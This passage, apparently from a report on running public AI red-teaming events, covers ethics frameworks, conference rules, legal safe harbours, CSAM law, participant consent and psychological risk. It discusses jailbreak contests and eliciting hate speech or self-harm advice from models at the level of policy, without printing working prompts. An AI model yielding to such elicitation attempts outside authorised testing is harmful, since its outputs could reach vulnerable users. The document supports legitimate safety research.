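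Kohno and colleagues made the case artificially simple to separate the two kinds of reasoning, and they do not recommend following either strictly. They instead suggest a procedure called ethics modelling, in which researchers list the benefits and harms of each possible decision for each stakeholder, and then the rights it would respect or violate. Researchers do this twice, first assuming that no attacker appears and then assuming that one does. They should finish before deciding, because it is easy to choose an action first and then find a theory that permits it.

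A harder case arises if the hypothetical event includes a challenge about self-harm. Suppose the developers suspect that in long conversations their models start giving dangerous advice to suicidal users, but they cannot reproduce the fault. The organiser thinks 300 people would probably find it, and expects about 15 of them to be upset for several days. (These figures are invented.)

A consequentialist would be inclined to go ahead with the public event, because the models may have millions of users and preventing even one death would outweigh 15 bad weeks. But the event also has to be better than the alternatives. If ten paid specialists with clinical support would probably find the same fault, and only one or two of them would be upset, the organiser should hire the specialists. The calculation also has to include harm to the judges, who would read the worst replies, and the chance that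 the developers fail to fix what the participants find.

A deontologist would ask what the volunteers know and whether they are free to refuse. Kant's version of deontology forbids treating a person merely as a means to someone else's end. Organizers would break this rule if volunteers discovered the topic only when the model's reply appeared, however valuable the result, but not if volunteers knew the topic beforehand and could choose another challenge without losing their chance of a prize.

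So far both theories allow a well-designed challenge, but they disagree if honesty would make it less effective. Suppose a frank warning would drive away half the volunteers, including people with experience of depression who would be most likely to find the fault. A consequentialist might soften the warning, but a deontologist would refuse to.

Organisers should adopt the deontologist's answer. They want their event to take place, so they will tend to overestimate its benefits, which are hard to measure. They can tell much more easily whether a warning is honest. A consequentialist could support the same policy, because people who feel tricked will not volunteer again. The organiser should therefore offer the self-harm challenge only to volunteers who choose it after an accurate description, and only if specialists could not do the work with less harm. If something the description left out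 upsets several people on the first morning, the organiser should pause the challenge to tell the remaining volunteers about it.

If an organiser gives no warning and nobody is upset, that does not prove the decision was right. Kohno and colleagues distinguish between judging an act by what happened and judging it by what was likely to happen. On the second view, the organiser was wrong to give no warning if people were likely to be upset.

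### What conferences require, and when

An organiser who plans to publish will have to satisfy a conference's ethics rules. USENIX Security, one of the four leading security conferences, has changed its rules every year. For 2025, it required authors to discuss ethics and open science and gave them an extra page to do so. Its guidelines encouraged them to consider "the full spectrum of stakeholders" and to read the Menlo Report.

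The 2026 rules were stricter. According to IEEE's *USENIX Security 2026*, authors had to attest that they had read the ethics guidelines, believed their research and their plans for it were ethical, and had attached an ethics appendix of up to one page. The chairs could reject a paper without review if these statements were missing or inadequate. In *Ethics in Security and Privacy 2*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, Li (2026) quotes the rule that authors had to consider everyone the research may affect, including companies, society at large and the research team itself. Authors had to describe the effects of their procedures as well as those of publication. For an elicitation event, that would include effects on the judges.

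For the 2027 conference, USENIX made the ethics appendix optional again but still strongly encourages one. Reviewers will assess the ethics of every paper and may recommend rejection on ethical grounds. USENIX expects established methods to need little analysis, so that effort can go to new or substantial risks. A public event that deliberately produces abusive text would pose risks of that kind.

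Machine-learning conferences ask for shorter answers. NeurIPS, one of the largest, uses its 2025 checklist to ask authors whether they described the risks participants faced, disclosed those risks to them and obtained any necessary board approval. It also asks about safeguards for releasing data or models that people could easily misuse. ICML, another leading conference, required an impact statement in 2025 but offered a stock sentence for papers that raise no particular concern. An author could complete either the checklist or the statement without mentioning judges.

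All of these checks happen after the research is done. According to Sri Ramulu and colleagues, the research ethics committee at another leading conference, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, also reviews fully written papers. Narayanan and Zevenbergen point out that such a review cannot prevent harm caused by doing the research. They add that programme committees rarely include ethics specialists, and that each committee disbands after its conference, so it passes on little of what it learned. Kohno and colleagues illustrate the problem of late review with an invented paper in which researchers scanned the internet and crashed insulin pumps in hospitals. The committee can reject the paper, cut the relevant section or attach a note, but none of these would help the patients.

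Late review still has some value. It can stop authors from publishing a dangerous prompt, and the prospect of rejection may make researchers more careful from the start. But conference review does not constrain an organiser who never submits a paper. USENIX tells authors that they should address ethics "prior to conducting research", and an organiser can follow that advice by writing the one-page appendix before recruiting anyone. Somebody with the power to cancel the event, such as the sponsor, should then read it. Stanford already runs a scheme that requires researchers to reflect on ethics and society before they receive funding, and Kohno and colleagues recommend it as a model.

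### Where the comparison with vulnerability research fails

An elicitation event resembles a search for software flaws in several ways. Outsiders attack a product to make it safer, their results could help criminals as well as the developer, and nobody knows in advance what they will find. The Menlo method suits these conditions. It works less well when applied to models because a fault in a model may have no patch and the evidence of the fault may itself be harmful.

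Dittrich and Kenneally treat the disclosure of a flaw partly as a matter of timing, because criminals may exploit the news faster than developers can respond. Delaying publication helps with ordinary software because developers eventually repair the flaw. If training only makes a jailbreak less likely to work, publishing it may never be safe.

The medical implant is a closer comparison because nobody could repair that either, but Kohno and colleagues assumed that nobody would attack it. An organiser cannot assume that nobody will use a jailbreak, which strengthens the consequentialist case for withholding the exact prompt. Users still have a right to know that a model is unreliable, for example in responding to a teenager in distress. The organiser can respect that right by describing the failure without explaining how to cause it.

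The harmfulness of the evidence makes a bigger difference to the people at the event. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a US defence agency contest that ended in 2025, AI systems searched real open-source programs for flaws, most of which the organisers had planted. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a team earned one or two points for an input that made a program misbehave, for instance by crashing, and three to six for a patch that fixed the flaw and kept the program working. Participants in a hate-speech challenge usually have no way to repair the model, so all the points go to producing more hate speech.

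Harm at an elicitation event grows as participants elicit more harmful outputs. Each new example harms the judges about as much as the one before, while the developers learn less from each one. An organiser can close a challenge once there are enough examples to establish the fault, even if participants are still enjoying it, a rule that software contests rarely need.

Because there is no patch, the benefit also depends on what the developers do next. Feffer and colleagues' list of questions for red-teaming includes who is responsible for reducing the risks it reveals and how they will be held accountable. The organiser of the hypothetical event should get written answers from all four developers before the first session. If a developer will not commit to acting on the results, there is much less reason to ask thirty people to read them.

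## Getting legal permission and ruling out illegal content

The four developers in the hypothetical event also have to give permission, because their ordinary terms forbid much of what the participants will try. An AI company's usage policy lists the outputs that users must not seek. According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024), these lists generally go beyond what is illegal. A user who breaks the policy also breaks the terms of service, their contract with the company. The company can then close the account or take legal action.

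### What participants risk without permission

The most likely penalty is losing an account, which is serious for someone who also uses that account at work. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate flaws. According to the Stanford HAI brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, company policies do not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to US national security.

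A company could also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges under it. Someone who types an offensive prompt into an account they are entitled to use has a good defence, particularly since the Supreme Court narrowed the Act in the 2021 case Van Buren v. United States. The defence is weaker for someone who opens a second account after a ban, or who gets an AI agent to enter another company's server.

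In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would stop charging people under the Act for good-faith security research. The policy may not protect everyone at an elicitation event, because a model that insults people does not obviously have a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) that the department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, had asked the department for guidance on AI but had not received it. The policy also applies only to federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue.

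Copyright law poses a smaller risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including software, and the US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years. In 2024 it declined to recommend one for research on harmful AI outputs. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* treats the decision as partly good news because the remaining risk concerns only some techniques. Breaking encryption to study a model for reasons other than security is probably still illegal. This matters little to people typing prompts into a chatbot, but it could matter if an organiser let them take apart a device containing a model. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

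### Promises not to sue or ban

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from legal action or loss of their accounts. Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to promise a legal safe harbour, which means not suing researchers who test their models in good faith and follow accepted rules for reporting flaws. They also asked for a technical safe harbour, which means not suspending those researchers' accounts. Researchers need both, because a company that has promised not to sue can still end a project by closing an account. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 supporting the idea.

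Companies have some reason to hesitate, because a fraudster who wants a convincing scam email can claim to be doing research, and the prompts may look identical. Developers also suspend accounts to stop misuse, so every exempt account weakens that protection. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies could let independent bodies, such as universities, decide which researchers qualify. This would keep out most fraudsters, but it would favour people with institutional backing, and public events are meant to reach people without it. An organised event mostly avoids the problem because the developer can issue access for a known set of laptops over two days and watch how people use it.

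Developers have since adopted parts of the proposal. HackerOne (2026) launched a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if somebody else does. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures or produce unintended outputs, which includes most elicitation challenges. But each company has to opt in, whereas HackerOne's older statement on ordinary security research applies to new programmes by default. Adopting the new statement also does not widen what a programme covers, so if a company has invited tests of its website only, its chatbot remains off limits.

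Other promises are narrower. IBM (2025) protects good-faith testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", and it is doubtful that this covers a hate-speech contest. OpenAI also invites hackers to report security flaws. CyberScoop reports that it selects outside red-teamers through an application process and has a separate programme for safety and misuse. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers testing done solely to find a reportable vulnerability, and limits researchers to what is needed to prove it exists. A contest that rewards repeated examples of the same failure would be hard to fit within that limit. An organiser therefore needs an agreement that describes the event itself, and can't treat a public safe-harbour page as permission to hold it.

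### How DEF CON 2023 got permission

The organisers of DEF CON 2023 negotiated agreements of this kind, and needed consent from both the conference and the developers. AI Village wrote to DEF CON after August 2022, enclosing a research paper by Anthropic on red-teaming AI models and testimony from people who had done it. DEF CON told the group to sign up some developers and come back. Staff at the AI companies who knew the group understood the plan, but their lawyers and communications departments did not, so an engineer's informal support does not amount to permission.

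After the successful trial in March 2023, the developers became more interested. The organisers needed API keys, the codes that let software use a model, with high usage limits. They also needed the developers not to cancel the keys when people repeatedly asked for forbidden content. Most of the developers were already customers of Scale AI, a company that collects human feedback for training models and had a secure way to store such keys. Scale agreed to host the contest.

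Because the White House was going to announce the event, the highest levels of each company had to agree to take part. The announcement on 4 May named six model developers, and Cohere and Meta joined later. The final agreement delayed the disclosure of any flaws until six months after the conference. Participants worked on secured laptops, partly to reduce the temptation to publish a flaw early. Since the developers had agreed to the tests, participants never had to break a developer's terms.

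The negotiations left the organisers only three months to prepare. They had White House support, which few later organisers can expect, so a smaller event might need to allow at least as much time for its own negotiations.

AI Village first planned to use image models but switched to text because images have a much greater psychological effect. The switch also lowered the legal risk, since the most serious offences participants might commit by accident involve sexual images of children.

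### Why permission does not cover child sexual abuse material

A developer can waive its own rights but cannot authorise a crime. Making or possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is generally illegal, even if the person did it to make a model safer. A tester's good intentions may persuade a prosecutor not to bring charges, but testers cannot rely on that.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, explained in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024) that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but not, for example, faked pornographic images of real teenagers. She added that online platforms will report all of this material to the authorities, whether or not it is protected.

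A federal appeals court applied the constitutional protection on 25 August 2026, in United States v. Anderegg. A Wisconsin man had used an image model to make thousands of realistic abuse images. The court held that he could not be prosecuted for possessing such images in his own home if they showed no particular child, according to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* (2026). But he was also charged with producing and distributing the images and sending them to a child. The lower court had dismissed only the possession charge, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's case summary, *U.S. v. Anderegg* (2026).

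The ruling gives an elicitation event almost no protection. Participants in a conference hall are not at home, and submitting an image to a judge could count as distributing it. Nobody can be sure that a generated face does not resemble a real child. The ruling also binds only federal courts in three Midwestern states.

Pfefferkorn has argued that the law puts well-meaning testers at legal risk. When she spoke to Mithani (2025) for *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, federal law did not protect companies or researchers who test models for child sexual abuse material. Some states, including Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their possession laws, but a tester there could still face federal charges. Even Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child abuse, avoids some tests because its staff don't know which ones are legal.

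Pfefferkorn would prefer Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour. The Justice Department could instead publish a "comfort letter" promising not to prosecute testers, or the president could issue an executive order, but a later administration could withdraw either one. Private agreements between the department and individual companies would not work on a large scale. Some members of Congress dislike the idea of helping large technology companies, and another concern is that offenders would pose as testers. To keep offenders out, Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors. This limit would be sensible, but it would exclude the volunteers at a public event.

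In January 2026, after the chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real people without their consent, Pfefferkorn called for immediate congressional hearings on a safe harbour for testing, according to Stanford HAI's page *Riana Pfefferkorn*. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 had already made it a federal crime, in many circumstances, to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including one made with AI. It did not create the safe harbour she wants.

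### Authorised testing in the UK

British law has no equivalent of the American exception for private possession (Gullon-Scott, 2026, *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive In Britain*). Creating, possessing or distributing AI-generated abuse images is illegal in Britain, and testers have the same problem as in the United States. One speaker in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) told the House of Lords that testers "could be liable to prosecution if they create illegal images during testing".

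Parliament responded in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April. Since 29 June, ministers have had the power to create a defence for people they authorise to test whether technology can produce certain illegal material. Ministers must write regulations before the Act protects any tester, and the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* explains that Parliament must approve those regulations. Ministers may charge fees, attach conditions to each authorisation and make it an offence to break those conditions.

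The UK government expects to authorise only "a small number of organisations", such as AI developers and charities, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. The institute plans to consult experts on how to stop images leaking and protect testers' wellbeing. An open contest with 300 strangers is nearly the opposite of that arrangement, so its organiser is unlikely to be authorised even after the regulations exist.

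The Act's list of offences also suggests what else to exclude. It covers extreme pornography and sexual images of adults made without their consent. Requesting such an image of an adult is also an offence, so a participant might break the law by typing a prompt even if the model refuses it. The list also includes possessing advice on how to abuse children, which can be plain text. Switching off image generation therefore reduces the legal risk but does not remove it.

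### What the hypothetical event needs before registration

The organiser should have the following permissions in writing, each signed by someone authorised to give it. A lawyer should read them together, because one party's terms may conflict with what another has allowed.

| Who gives permission | What the document should say |
|---|---|
| Each of the four developers | The models, dates and challenge topics; that participants may break the usual usage policy within those topics; that the company will not cancel the event's keys, ban participants from their own accounts or sue over permitted testing |
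| The company hosting the contest software | That it will store and display text that its own rules may forbid |
| The venue or conference | That participants may elicit the listed content despite the code of conduct, and in which rooms |
| The university | That its team may hold and analyse the logs |

The developers' promises should cover the judges and the university team as well as the participants. The developers should also specify who can approve a new challenge overnight, because an organiser who improvises one may take everyone outside the agreement. The same negotiation should cover confidentiality terms.

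Permission should never cover sexual content involving anyone under 18, whether in images, text or audio. The organiser should also exclude sexual images of real people and extreme pornography, and turn off image generation and uploads unless a challenge needs them. Participants should not bring their own modified image models, because the UK Act also creates an offence of possessing a model adapted to create abuse images, although that offence had not come into force by late August 2026. Weapons-related challenges need separate limits.

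The rules must ban trying to produce illegal content as well as producing it, since a request the model refuses may still be an attempted crime. The organiser also should not rely on a developer's assurance that it has cleaned the training data. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary tests on a model whose makers had filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as images of children. The model could still produce a picture of a child wearing glasses.

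Prohibited material may appear anyway, and software that saves every output would store it automatically. The organiser's lawyer should write a procedure for this before the event. The participant stops and calls a named member of staff. Nobody takes a screenshot or sends the output to the event's judges, because a volunteer who collects evidence, even to be helpful, could commit an offence. The lawyer then decides how to report the material and whether the law requires the organiser to preserve or delete the file.

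### Admitting participants from several countries

If the event moves online, participants may be subject to the law where they live as well as where the organiser is based. The US Justice Department's policy does not bind prosecutors elsewhere, and a British participant cannot rely on Anderegg. Developers do not offer their models in every country, so their agreements should list the countries from which people may take part.

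Travelling to a single venue does not always free participants from the laws of their home country. Once the UK offence on image generators is in force, it will apply to British nationals and companies abroad. The simplest policy for sexual content is to apply the strictest rule to everyone, because the event loses little by excluding such content.

Removing every output that is illegal somewhere would not work for political speech, because it might leave few challenges on hate speech or false claims about politicians. Holocaust denial, for example, is a crime in Germany but legal in the United States, and Thailand imprisons people for insulting its king. The organiser should instead admit people only from countries whose law a lawyer has checked, and close particular challenges to participants who could face prosecution for them. Those participants should get a different challenge worth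 the same number of points, so that they can compete for a prize without breaking the law at home.

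## Telling participants the risks and obtaining consent

After the developers agree to the tests, the organiser also needs consent from the people who will carry them out. In research ethics, consent means an informed and free decision to take part. Contests usually require entrants to accept terms and conditions, which cover who can win, who may use the entries and who is liable if something goes wrong. But entrants can accept these terms without knowing what the work will be like.

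### What consent requires

For consent to be valid, people must have the relevant information, understand it, decide without improper pressure and have a way to withdraw. The Common Rule, as reproduced in Columbia University's *General requirements for informed consent (45 CFR 46.116)*, requires researchers to use understandable language, give people enough opportunity to consider the decision and minimise "the possibility of coercion or undue influence". Coercion means threatening someone with a loss if they refuse, while undue influence usually means offering so much that they stop weighing the risk. These rules bind only the research the regulation covers, but they are a sensible standard for any event that could upset people.

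A contract requires much less than informed consent. Gray Swan's *Terms of Service* (2024), which cover the company's AI services, took effect as soon as a customer created an account or used the service. Doing either also counted as acknowledging that the customer had read and understood the terms, though it is poor evidence that they understood them.

Singapore's 2024 challenge gave participants a better chance to understand the task. At a training workshop before the contest, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence explained the rules and goals and went through several examples (University of Tokyo, 2024). The workshop was meant to standardise how people tested the models, not to obtain consent, but people who have seen examples can judge much better whether they want to continue.

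### The HackAPrompt 2023 rules

Entrants to HackAPrompt accepted Prompt Labs' *Terms of Service for the "HackAPrompt" Competition* (2023) by taking part. They acknowledged that their attacks could produce "unexpected and potentially offensive text". They participated at their own risk, and Prompt Labs accepted no liability for loss or damage, even if caused by its own negligence. The code of conduct prohibited offensive or discriminatory prompts, and the company could remove without notice submissions containing hate speech or explicit material.

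The ban on offensive prompts suited HackAPrompt, where contestants mostly tried to make a model print a harmless phrase. It would make no sense in a hate-speech challenge, because participants could hardly win without breaking it, and the organiser could then disqualify anyone. The code also prohibited materials that violate the terms of platforms such as OpenAI, but the contest defined "prompt hacking" to include jailbreaking, so entrants could not tell from the rules whether the developers had given permission.

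The terms meet the information requirement least well of the four. The warning about offensive text does not describe what kind might appear or how bad it might be, and the terms offer no help to anyone it upsets. They define prompt hacking clearly, which helps understanding, but entrants from more than 50 countries had to read legal English, and nobody checked whether they understood it.

Participation in the contest was more clearly voluntary, since most people were entering from home and could easily ignore it. However, the terms set no minimum age and do not mention withdrawal. In practice, contestants could leave early by closing the browser, and they kept their scores because Prompt Labs counted only each person's best submission. The terms offer no way to take back a submission before the company published it.

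The negligence clause would be unacceptable in regulated research. HHS quotes the rule that consent may not release, or appear to release, the investigator, sponsor or institution "from liability for negligence". Prompt Labs is registered in Maryland, where the rule also covers privately funded research, so the clause could have caused trouble if the contest had counted as human-subjects research. The clause is also unfair. An organiser can reasonably ask adults to accept a risk that remains after sensible precautions, but not to bear the consequences of careless mistakes that only the organiser could have prevented.

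### Rules at other events

Gray Swan admits only adults to its Arena and disclaims liability for "any type of damages". It explains that jailbreaking can produce harmful or objectionable outputs, but does not warn entrants that reading them could be upsetting. Such a warning may have seemed unnecessary because the current challenges concern security and reliability. Entrants grant an irrevocable licence to their submissions, so they cannot withdraw what they wrote even if they stop playing.

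For a contest at DEF CON 2025, Gray Swan offered four tiers of challenges and told participants that "details are revealed only when you encounter them". Surprise makes the game more fun, but people cannot consent to a topic they don't know about. A short label such as "racist abuse" or "fraud" would have kept most of the surprise.

The same rules include the company's general payout policy, which rolls winnings of less than $100 over to future arenas. The policy could not have affected the DEF CON prizes, which were $250 each. But a person who had won $60 elsewhere and wanted to stop would have to keep playing or give up the money.

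The *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, from the mobile-phone industry's trade association, GSMA, gives participants more choice. They pick a task from a given category, work in 25-minute sessions and are not penalized for failed attempts. But the agreement does not cover disturbing content or leaving early, and participants compete to complete as many tasks as possible, so anyone who pauses falls behind.

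### Consent to outputs that nobody can predict

An organiser cannot list in advance what participants will read, because the models generate it during the event. AI Village's "good nurses" prompt shows that even a harmless request can produce something unwelcome. But the organiser has some control, because instructions influence what participants try to elicit. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, and concludes that instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal. Some instructions named a single risk and divided it into subcategories, while others never defined harm.

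Organisers can therefore obtain consent by category. They name a few kinds of harm, describe the worst output from a rehearsal in each, and let participants choose among them. The categories have to be narrow, since "violence" could mean a bar fight or torture. Participants should also be told that a model may produce output outside the categories they chose. They are entitled to this information even if it does not reduce distress.

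Another method is to let participants choose their own topics. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic asked crowdworkers to make a model behave badly. The instructions described the content workers might encounter, required no particular topic and encouraged them to stay within their "personal risk tolerance". Other workers reviewed the transcripts, and they could see a preview and skip any they did not want to read. This gave people real control, but it would suit a contest less well because competitors drift towards the topics that score the most points.

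Participants may also misjudge the risk because they think only about what they will read. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) note that red-teamers often have to play the attacker, for example by adopting the coded language of white supremacists. They compare this with acting, and cite research in which people showed physical signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a character they knew was virtual. Knowing that the victim is software may not be enough protection, so an organiser should warn participants about the prompts they will write as well as the replies they will read.

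Feelings can also change during a session, so a person who happily agreed at the start might refuse half an hour later. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, asked 20 South Koreans who had attended universities outside Seoul to spend 45 minutes eliciting stereotypes about that group from AI models. Some initially laughed at how blunt the models' replies were, but stopped finding them funny as they became more realistic.

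It is better to ask participants for consent again when the category changes, or when a challenge is likely to produce something much worse than the last one, than to ask before every challenge. At DEF CON 2023, participants had 21 challenges in 50 minutes. Spending 15 seconds on a notice before each one would have taken more than five minutes, and many people would have clicked through without reading.

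A right to skip challenges is of little use if participants who skip can't win. Suppose the hypothetical event has 12 challenges, three in each of four categories, and counts only each participant's best six. Someone who avoids one category can still choose from nine challenges, and someone who avoids two has exactly six, which puts them at a disadvantage but doesn't disqualify them.

It is harder to let people leave a contest without putting them at a disadvantage. Kim and colleagues could promise full payment to anyone who stopped, and one participant did stop ten minutes early. A contest organiser can let people keep their fee and their points, but a person who leaves after 20 minutes has less time to score. The organiser should tell participants this plainly.

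### Pressure to take part

Prize money does not automatically invalidate consent, since adults often take unpleasant jobs for money. It becomes a problem when it persuades people to ignore a risk that would otherwise put them off, which is more likely if they are short of money. How an organiser divides the money also matters. Learn Prompting's *NEW*, the newsletter that launched HackAPrompt 2.0, announced $50,000 for eliciting weapons-related content and $60,000 for a later track on agents and other topics. A contestant who objected to the weapons track had to give up any chance at nearly half the money.

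Prizes also reward people for continuing. The trust and safety professionals whom Ganguli and colleagues interviewed recommended paying people for their time, because quotas add to the stress of viewing harmful material. Anthropic paid its transcript reviewers at least $20 an hour, but it paid many of the people who wrote the attacks $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations. To avoid this pressure, an organiser could pay everyone a flat fee and keep the prizes small. Paying nothing would also avoid it, but *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls fair compensation crucial, along with informed consent and mental health resources.

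Some participants hope that taking part will lead to a job. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground* invites people to build the kind of verified record that "gets you hired for high-paying security engagements". This is a benefit, particularly for people without a degree or contacts in the industry. But a person who thinks employers are watching will find it harder to skip a challenge. Public profiles should therefore show what participants achieved but not which challenges they declined.

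A college can pressure students to take part without meaning to. SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states for the 2023 contest at DEF CON. A student may feel unable to say no when somebody else has paid for the flight and a lecturer is standing nearby. There is no evidence that any of these students felt this way, but the organiser can easily reduce the risk by promising that travel money and course credit do not depend on taking part. Students who decline should have something else to do, and staff should not ask them why.

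The most difficult case is an event that recruits people because they belong to a group the harm targets. Excluding them for their own protection would be patronising, and they are often the best testers. Kim and colleagues' participants based prompts on discrimination they had experienced, heard about or feared, and believed they could spot subtle prejudice that outsiders might miss. Many were proud of the work, and 14 of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short.

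The same participants' distress rose sharply during the session, and five had reactions that worried the researchers. One man felt ashamed even though all his attacks failed, because making them required him to keep presenting himself as inferior. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of the distress came from belonging to the targeted group, but Ahmad and colleagues also consider the risk especially concerning for marginalised people.

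Kim and colleagues took unusual care over consent. Their advertisement warned applicants of offensive content about their education. They screened applicants with a trauma questionnaire, turned away seven, and gave those seven information about counselling. At the start of the session, they explained the consent form aloud and continued only with people who agreed again. Participants' distress still rose, so good consent cannot replace other protections.

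A sense of duty can also pressure volunteers. One woman said the process was hurtful, but that such wounds had to accumulate for AI to become more ethical. An organiser should not tell volunteers that their community depends on them, even if their knowledge is hard to replace. Recruiting more people than the event needs would also help, because nobody would then have to stay to keep it going.

### Minors

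Security contests often admit teenagers. picoCTF's *Terms of Service* describe materials for school students aged 13 or older, and MITRE's *2026 eCTF Participant Agreement* (2025) admits some participants from 13. Others require participants to be at least 18, including Gray Swan and CISPA, a German cybersecurity research centre that runs a student hackathon and sets the limit in its *General Event and Participation Conditions*. The lower limits are a poor guide for elicitation events, because ordinary hacking contests do not ask participants to produce harmful content such as racial abuse.

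In research with minors, a parent usually gives permission and the young person gives assent, which means actively agreeing and not merely failing to object. Neither can replace the other. *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* (2025), a study of teenagers' chatbot use, reports that the researchers enrolled parents first and then invited their children, who were 13 to 17. They obtained written consent as well as parental permission, and interviewed the teenagers alone to protect their privacy and limit their parents' influence. An organiser should ask for assent in private for the same reasons, since teenagers can find it hard to refuse a keen parent.

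Teenagers can test AI systems without eliciting the worst material. In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran two-hour workshops for 17 people aged 13 to 17, which an ethics board approved and which paid $10 an hour. The teenagers tried to "break" an image generator, an image search and a search bar by finding results that were wrong or could hurt people. The researchers told them not to enter personal information or any prompt that would be unsuitable at school. The teenagers could record inappropriate outputs on a worksheet, which was sensible because a suitable prompt can still produce an unsuitable picture.

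The teenagers drew on their hobbies, identities and knowledge of current trends to find problems, so excluding young people would lose useful evidence. But most of them had some computing experience, and they worked in small groups with researchers beside them. Their findings therefore support separate, supervised workshops more than admitting teenagers to an open contest.

Events on hate speech, self-harm or weapons should admit only adults. On site, staff can check identification at the door. Online organisers should verify age before showing the first challenge, or choose milder challenges. A minor can easily tick a box marked "I am over 18", and checking a winner's age before paying the prize comes too late to prevent exposure.

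### A consent notice for the hypothetical event

The organiser of the hypothetical event could fit the following points on one page. The topics, fee and scoring rule are invented.

| Text of the notice | Reason |
|---|---|
| You will spend up to 50 minutes trying to make four AI models produce harmful text. The developers will use the results to look for faults, and a university team will study the conversations. | People need to know who benefits before they decide whether the work is worth it. |
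| The topics are racist abuse, sexist abuse, false claims about politicians, and fraud. The worst replies in our rehearsal were: [a plain description for each topic]. | A general warning about offensive text does not help anyone decide what to avoid. |
| A model may also produce something upsetting that you did not ask for. | The organiser cannot guarantee that replies will stay on topic. |
| You may have to write as someone whose views you hate. Some people feel upset or ashamed afterwards, even when the model refuses. | Newcomers may expect only the replies to affect them. |
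| We will ask you again before each topic. You may skip any topic without giving a reason. Only your best six of 12 challenges count. | People change their minds, and the scoring should let them. |
| You may leave at any time. You will keep your points and your $40 fee, but you cannot score after you leave. | This removes most of the cost of leaving and is honest about the rest. |
| We will not tell your college, your employer or a sponsor what you skipped or when you left. | A participant may fear disappointing someone who paid for the trip or might offer a job. |
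| We will record everything you type, so do not enter personal details. You can ask us to delete your conversations until [date]. | The organiser cannot recall copies after releasing the data. |
| Stay within the listed topics. Never ask for sexual content involving anyone under 18, even to see whether the model refuses. | The developers' permission covers only the listed topics, and the request itself may be a crime. |
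| If you are upset, speak to [name] in [room], or call [number] for free counselling until [date]. Keep successful prompts secret, but you may tell anyone how the session made you feel. | Distress may appear later, and people may think a confidentiality rule stops them from seeking support. |
| You keep your legal right to claim compensation if our carelessness harms you. | Participants should not have to insure the organiser against its own mistakes. |

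The organiser should send this page several days before the event, so that people can decide at home rather than in a queue with their friends. At the start of the session, someone with no authority over the participants should read it aloud and ask a couple of questions, such as what happens to a person's points if they leave. If anyone answers wrongly, the staff need to explain the notice again. The 30 judges need a different notice, because they can choose their topics only if the organiser sets up the judging queue to allow it.

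## Estimating the psychological risk

A consent notice can warn people that the work may upset them, but an organiser also has to judge how many it will upset, how badly and for how long. Nobody appears to have published a follow-up study of participants at a public elicitation event. The nearest evidence comes from content moderators, who review online posts and decide which to remove, and from a few small studies of red-teamers. Most of these people do the work for months or years, often with material far worse than an event would allow, so an organiser cannot simply apply the findings to a 50-minute session.

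### What moderators report

Researchers who study moderators look mainly for secondary traumatic stress, meaning trauma symptoms caused by exposure to other people's suffering, including through images and text. These symptoms, such as intrusive memories and constant watchfulness, resemble those of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Under the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, exposure through a screen counts as a cause of PTSD only if it is part of the person's work. A paid judge might meet that condition, but a volunteer who read the same text for fun would not, however distressed they became.

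The survey that later papers cite most often is *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, by Ruth Spence and colleagues (2024). In it, 188 moderators completed the CORE-10, ten questions about distress over the past week. Of these moderators, 53.0% scored above the cut-off, which means they may need clinical help. The scores of 34.6% were in the moderate-to-severe range, and only 6.9% were in the healthy range.

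Later papers have sometimes misreported these figures. The share of moderators with moderate to severe distress was 34.6%, but Pendse and colleagues give it as 93.1%. That is the share who scored outside the healthy range, which includes the roughly 40% of the sample whose scores were raised but below the clinical cut-off.

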